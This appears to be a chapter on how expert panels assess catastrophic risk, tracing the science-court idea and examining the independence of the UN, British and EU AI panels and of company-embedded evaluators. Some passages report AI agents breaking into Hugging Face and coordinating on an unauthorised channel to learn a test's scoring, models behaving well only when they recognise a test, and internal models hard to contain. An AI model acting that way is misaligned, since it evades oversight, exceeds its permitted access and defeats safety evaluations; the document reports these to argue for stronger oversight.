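Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, proposed in 1967 that scientists on opposite sides of a public dispute should argue before scientific judges. The judges, who would come from neighbouring fields and have no part in the dispute, would rule on facts, such as whether a given dose of radiation causes cancer, and leave policy to others. A task force under President Ford developed the plan, and by January 1977 leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial run. Then Jimmy Carter took office with other priorities, and it never took place.

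That year Minnesota's governor proposed a science court on the health effects of a power line that two utilities wanted to run across farmland. The farmers wanted the court to also consider whether the line was needed at all, and they wanted the governor to be the judge. He refused, and the court never met. Two academics who interviewed protesters concluded that they mainly objected to losing land without their consent, and had stressed health partly because they could get a hearing on it under official procedures. Even a sound ruling on the health effects would not have addressed the farmers' main complaint.

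Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had helped design the court, ran part of one at Syracuse University on the same kind of power line. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the leading scientists on each side had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. The two who feared a health risk wrote down their factual claims. Their opponents called the claims vague and untestable, but generally found a revised list much better. In this and a few other university trials, the two sides disagreed about less than anyone had thought. The data needed to settle the remaining disputes usually did not exist. Mazur concluded that the judges were unnecessary, and that the most useful product was a list of the facts both sides accepted and a shorter list of those they disputed.

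For a possible catastrophe, a panel cannot stop at the second list, because a government may have to act before the data exist. But the list would be a good starting point for a Delphi or IDEA exercise, since the experts would all be estimating the same clearly worded things. Mazur also noticed that the side winning the political fight never wanted to take part. A panel would therefore need the power to require a laboratory or company to answer, as the Department of Energy could with its researchers.

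The FDA came closer to a real science court in 1980, when it convened a public board of inquiry on the sweetener aspartame. *Let Them Eat Cake?* (1997) describes how the manufacturer, the objectors and the agency each nominated five scientists, and the acting commissioner chose one from each list. The three scientists heard evidence for three days and deliberated for ten months. They found that aspartame did not cause brain damage, but recommended against approval until further studies had ruled out brain tumours. In 1981 a new commissioner overruled them and approved aspartame.

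The commissioner and the board disagreed partly about how often that breed of rat develops brain tumours without aspartame. The commissioner thought the board had assumed too low a rate, and cited a Japanese study. But they also had to decide how much evidence of safety was enough, and the FDA had asked the board both whether aspartame might cause tumours and whether to allow it. If the board had given only a probability that aspartame causes tumours, it would have been easier to see whether the commissioner was rejecting its science or accepting a risk that the board would not.

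### Consensus or published dissent?

A single agreed finding is easier to act on. When a report is split, a government can quote whichever side suits it, and a company can present one dissenter as proof that the science is unsettled. Working towards agreement also makes members explain their reasoning, which resolves some disagreements, as in Mazur's trials.

But members can also agree because they are tired or because they defer to whoever is most senior. Rowe and Wright advise against adding rounds to force a consensus when people have good reasons to disagree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept its experts' scores anonymous and did not seek consensus, to limit peer pressure. A reported consensus can also include substantial disagreement. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when 90 per cent of experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale, so a consensus on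 "moderately vulnerable" could include both experts who answered "minimally vulnerable" and experts who answered "highly vulnerable".

For rare catastrophes, a consensus figure can obscure the most important information. Suppose 12 members of a 15-person panel put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and three put it at 1 in 20. The median is 1 in 10,000, which doesn't reflect the minority's view. The average is about 1 in 100, which nobody on the panel believes. A government given only these figures would not learn that a fifth of its experts see a serious chance of disaster.

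The panel could instead publish the spread of estimates and use Ord's formula to show where the members part ways:

| | Chance that the safety argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 members | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 members | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |

Readers can now see that the two groups disagree mostly about whether the argument works, and a government could pay someone to recheck it. The three dissenters should explain which step they distrust, because a number without an explanation would be as hard to assess as a vote without one.

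A panel should state its confidence separately from its estimate of the risk. The IPCC already grades how likely a result is and, separately, how much evidence and agreement support it. A risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 based on thousands of equipment tests deserves more confidence than the same estimate based on a hunch. The panel should base its confidence grade on things outsiders can check, such as how many independent arguments support the same conclusion, rather than on how sure its members feel. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

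### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

Expertise in a technology doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many deaths are worth risking for it. When Mazur first proposed a panel of judges, he said they would have "no special wisdom or moral prerogative" on how many cancers a society should accept. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from a collider, the chance of it destroying the Earth must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If society would tolerate only one, the chance must be a thousand times smaller. The same risk estimate could therefore meet one limit and fail the other, and physics can't determine which limit is right.

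An estimate is also less believable when a panel mixes it with a judgement about what should be done. Saeri and colleagues report their experts' probabilities, then argue that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks and that much more action is therefore needed. That may well be true, but a reader who opposes regulation could suspect the experts of choosing numbers to justify it. Such a reader would have less to object to if the panel reported only the probability.

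The separation can't be complete, because officials frame the question. They have to say roughly how precise an answer they need, for instance, since showing that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes far less work than showing that it is below 1 in a billion. Adrian Kent wanted the limit on acceptable risk agreed before the experiment, so that nobody could declare whatever number emerged to be "comfortable". But experts who know the limit may nudge their estimates to one side of it, perhaps without noticing. Officials could avoid this by fixing the limit in advance and keeping it sealed until every panel member has recorded a final estimate.

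## How independent are the expert panels now assessing AI?

Three official expert bodies now advise governments on the risks of advanced AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports to all member states. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after hosting an AI summit in 2023, reviews research. The EU's scientific panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. None of the three can ban a system, although a warning from the EU's panel can start a process that ends with a model's withdrawal.

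| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, except military ones | Review research on the safety of advanced AI | Advise regulators and warn them about dangerous models |
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40, the General Assembly appoints them | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | The European Commission |
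| Who pays | The UN, governments and a private fund | Mainly Britain | The EU |
| Can AI company employees take part? | Yes, as members | Yes, as advisers or reviewers | No |
| Interests | Members must declare them, but the UN need not publish them | The report lists contributors' employers | Experts' declarations are public |
| Disagreement | Members need not endorse every point | The 2024 edition printed an adviser's objection | A warning must give reasons |
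| Power over companies | None | None | Can prompt an investigation |

### The UN panel's rules

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires the panel to summarise existing research once a year without prescribing policy, and excludes military AI from its mandate. The panel can therefore examine whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not military uses of the same technology.

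Candidates for the UN's AI panel must give "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", including financial, professional and personal ones, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Negotiators strengthened this rule from a June draft (United Nations, 2025), which only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts. But the resolution doesn't name anyone to judge the disclosures, require the UN to publish them, or provide for recusal.

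More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's scientific panel on artificial intelligence. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, and the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, with the American delegation calling the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as Digital Watch reported. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it worried that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest.

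Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted a formal link between governments and the panel, and that richer countries firmly opposed it. The two sides settled for a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own procedures. This protects the panel from the vetoes that weaken the IPCC's summaries, but it also means that the members have to write their own conflict-of-interest rules, whereas governments write the IPCC's.

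The resolution allows no more than two members with the same employer, but doesn't exclude company staff. Oweke counts four members with main jobs at big American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* names Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a research scientist at Microsoft. Four of the 40 members could not win a vote on their own, though they may have disproportionate influence on technical questions.

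The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and up to three industry-linked experts in each working group. A longer version (2025) also suggested that a separate advisory council, meant to win political support, could amend the reports by a two-thirds majority. The UN was less strict about industry ties than the proposal and gave politicians less control over the text.

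The UN panel's independence is weaker on funding. The resolution provides UN staff only "within existing resources" and invites donations from governments, foundations and the private sector, which could include AI companies. In February, when a journalist suggested to the Secretary-General that the UN had no resources to spare, he replied that he had no doubt funding could be found, according to the UN transcript. The General Assembly may also decide in 2027 whether the panel continues, the same year its first comprehensive report is due. Governments that dislike the report could try to persuade others to let the panel lapse instead of disputing its findings.

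### Britain's report and its chair

Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, to chair the other international assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the UK government's notice about the report, a panel advises him on its content. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could each nominate an adviser. By July 2025, at least half of the 28 national advisers on the UK government's list worked for governments or state agencies. The US adviser was a Commerce Department lawyer, and Japan's was Sony's chief technology officer.

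These advisers cannot veto the text, because the independent experts who write it have the final say. The 2024 interim edition included one adviser's objection that the wording might make humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what people did. This is a small example of the kind of published dissent that would have helped Michael Osterholm when he served on the US biosecurity board.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. Balaraman Ravindran, India's adviser to the British-led report, also sits on it. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, represented the UN among the report's advisers and now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Sharing people saves time and brings experience, but when the two reports agree, a government shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. The UN panel also cites the British-led report for its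 view that assurance about AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

Bengio has other roles too. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that in April 2025 Britain gave notice of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Britain's first stated reason was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". According to Kahl, Bengio also joined the board of a British research programme and leads a project that it funds. Kahl objects that each role may be properly managed, but there is no evidence that anyone checks how they fit together. Britain had an obvious reason to use an institute that already worked with the chair, but a standing conflict-of-interest committee would at least review all his roles together.

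His intellectual interest may matter more than the contract. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, according to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page. He set up the non-profit to develop a safer alternative to AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. A panel finding that today's way of training agents is dangerous would strengthen the case for LawZero's work. Bengio probably started LawZero because he already believed that training agents this way is dangerous, much as the biologists who warned about mirror life went on to organise work on it. A panel on AI needs to hear his view, but as chair he also helps decide how much space it gets.

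### The EU panel

The EU's AI Act (2024) is stricter about company ties. Experts on its panel must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they must declare their interests publicly. Industry gets seats on a separate advisory forum, alongside civil society and academics. The ozone treaty similarly gave separate jobs to industry's engineers and the scientists who measured the damage.

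The panel can do more than publish. It can act in these stages:

1. If the experts suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with the facts and their reasons.
2. They can ask the Commission to demand information from the developer, if they need it for their work.
3. The Commission can then evaluate the model, and can appoint independent experts to help.
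4. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Commission selects the panel and makes the decisions at every stage after an alert. It could ignore a warning for political reasons, such as a trade dispute with the United States. Still, the panel has the power to get information, unlike the UN's panel, which can only work with published material. The main gap is that the Act mostly applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a more dangerous model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the panel's reach.

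### What critics said about the UN's first report

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had about three months to write its first report. Its members met online more than 60 times and in person once, for three days. The panel published the report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week.

A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argued that readers had to take the panel's independence on trust, but stressed that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

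The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains no declarations of individual members' interests. It names the panel's donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It does not give the amounts or conditions of their funding. The amounts matter because a donor that covered 80 per cent of the costs could threaten the next report by leaving, while one that covered 2 per cent would have little influence. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

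Tucker and colleagues also thought the panel had understated its disagreements. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point", so a reader cannot tell how many members disagreed, or about what. If 39 of the 40 members agreed that AI helps criminals with cyberattacks, but only 25 agreed that science offers no reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, both findings would look the same in the report. The panel describes its mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus.

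Some of those disagreements came out in September, when several members spoke to journalists in New York. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa also thought the debate had become too polarised. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagreed about the extrapolations. Barral's employer would benefit from a calmer debate, but Ressa, who doesn't work for an AI company, expressed a similar view. Including this disagreement in the report itself, with the reasons on each side, would help governments.

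The critics' other main complaint is less convincing. They thought the report gave too much prominence to catastrophic risks and the most advanced systems, in line with the research of some prominent members. The executive summary does discuss catastrophe, but much of the report covers jobs, neglected languages, deepfakes, human rights and children's safety. Tucker and colleagues study the governance and social effects of AI, so the emphasis they wanted also matches their own research. They are right, though, that the panel should have explained how it chose its priorities, because without a published method neither side can show that its preferred emphasis is justified.

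In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) raised a related objection to the panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording hides the people who build and train them. A definition can affect a risk assessment because it suggests whether to look for the cause of an accident in the machine or in a company's decisions. But the panel also says in the same report that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards.

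### How the UN has answered

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* presents two rules as its safeguards for impartiality: members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. Members have also promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. None of this meets the request for public declarations, because a promise to ignore instructions doesn't cover members' shares, grants or careers.

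The UN has a better answer on government interference. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether states could filter the panel's text. The members had full discretion over the July report, and the UN states that it neither reviews nor approves their findings. The critics also wanted a clear separation from the UN's digital office, which has its own policies to promote and whose head coordinates the secretariat. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on content, which partly provides that separation.

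The question of funders came up again in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Public declarations from the start would have let the UN explain those ties before a newspaper reported them.

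### Evidence from the companies under assessment

Even a panel with no ties to industry would have to rely on industry's evidence. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, by a count the UN panel cites. When a developer assesses the danger of its own new model, it usually makes each of these choices:

1. It decides which dangers to look for.
2. It designs or chooses the tests.
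3. It runs them, often on a model nobody outside can use.
4. It compares the results with a limit that it set itself.
5. It decides what to publish.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A lenient choice at any step of this testing can produce a reassuring result without anyone lying. The panel depends on evidence from the companies too. For example, it cited two documents from Anthropic, an AI developer, to support its statement that nobody outside the companies verifies their danger limits.

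Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for warning about self-assessment and then relying on evidence from developers or people close to them. One of their examples is the finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. That finding comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, not a developer, but METR needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

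The UN panel's evidence on mathematics is tied more closely to an AI company. The panel charts scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, rising from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The research group Epoch AI built the test with money from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this at the time. The progress is real, and rival companies' models have made it too. But a panel that used the test to compare OpenAI with its competitors would need to know that OpenAI helped pay for it.

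AI evaluators also face a problem that drug regulators don't, because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model would break a safety rule in 10 per cent of real cases, but recognises half of its tests and follows the rule in all of those. The tests would show a rate of only 5 per cent. To detect this, an evaluator may need to read the model's reasoning or examine its internal workings, and for most of the leading models only the developer can grant that access.

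An incident in July 2026 shows what outsiders can learn when they get such access. While OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but could not have worked out that motive from its own records.

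The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, a short report published in September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes an agent that had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let it do so. The panel concluded that stopping this attack gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. It published within about two months, whereas an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The faster process also means that, as Oweke notes, the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

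### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two developers gave outsiders more regular access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or how they work internally. Each group works within an agreed scope. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

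These are large improvements on a company assessing its own models, but the conditions matter. An assessor whose scope covers hacking may find nothing wrong with a model that is dangerous in biology. Redactions can protect secrets that would help an attacker, but they can also remove the detail that makes a finding alarming. A two-month delay may be harmless for a report on general methods, but if the report covers a model that the company will replace in three months, the public would have only one month to use the findings. Companies could address some of these problems by letting evaluators disclose how much text was removed, how long publication was delayed, and which questions they were not allowed to examine.

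Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot end that arrangement, because its examiners work for the state and enter by law, whereas Anthropic agreed to let METR's staff in and could decline to renew the arrangement after a damaging report. Even legal protection may not keep examiners independent. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks and found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they worked in.

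Payment is another source of dependence, because an evaluator that needs a developer's fees has more reason to soften its report. METR has said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. One way to reduce dependence on fees is for all developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to choose the evaluators. A developer could then not reward or drop an evaluator because of its findings.

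Some evaluators have closer ties to the field. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is partly owned by a rival, Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. Researchers from Apollo, another evaluator, published a joint study with OpenAI researchers in July 2026. Anthropic's stake could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, and the joint work could make Apollo gentler, though neither tie shows that anyone's judgement has changed. Few people can do this work, and a rule against any past collaboration might exclude most of them.

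### Should company scientists have seats?

The best argument for including company scientists is that they know things nobody else does, because only a few firms have trained the largest models and those firms publish only part of what they learn. People close to the technology may also be better at judging how fast it is advancing, as Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasts suggests. Without them, a panel could spend a year assessing systems that are already out of date.

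Some company scientists also worry about their own models. Axios reported in November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

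This complicates the survey finding that people who work on a technology tend to see less danger in it. We don't know what share of staff "many employees" represents, and worried staff have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But a panel that excluded everyone at these companies as too optimistic would have shut out some of the people with the most recent reasons for alarm.

Appointing a company scientist doesn't necessarily give a panel access to what she knows from unpublished work. A Google DeepMind scientist on the UN panel serves in a personal capacity, but may still owe her employer confidentiality. The panel's task is also to summarise existing research, which leaves little room for what a member has seen in an unpublished test. She can usefully explain published results and spot technical errors, but someone without a job in the industry, such as an academic who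 left a developer a year ago, could do much of this too.

The staff described by Axios would probably be more useful to a panel as protected witnesses than as members. A panel would need to be able to hear them in private, and the law would need to stop their employers from punishing them. The witnesses could tell the panel which test results to ask for, and the EU's experts could then ask the Commission to demand those results. People with no stake in the company would still have to judge what the results meant.
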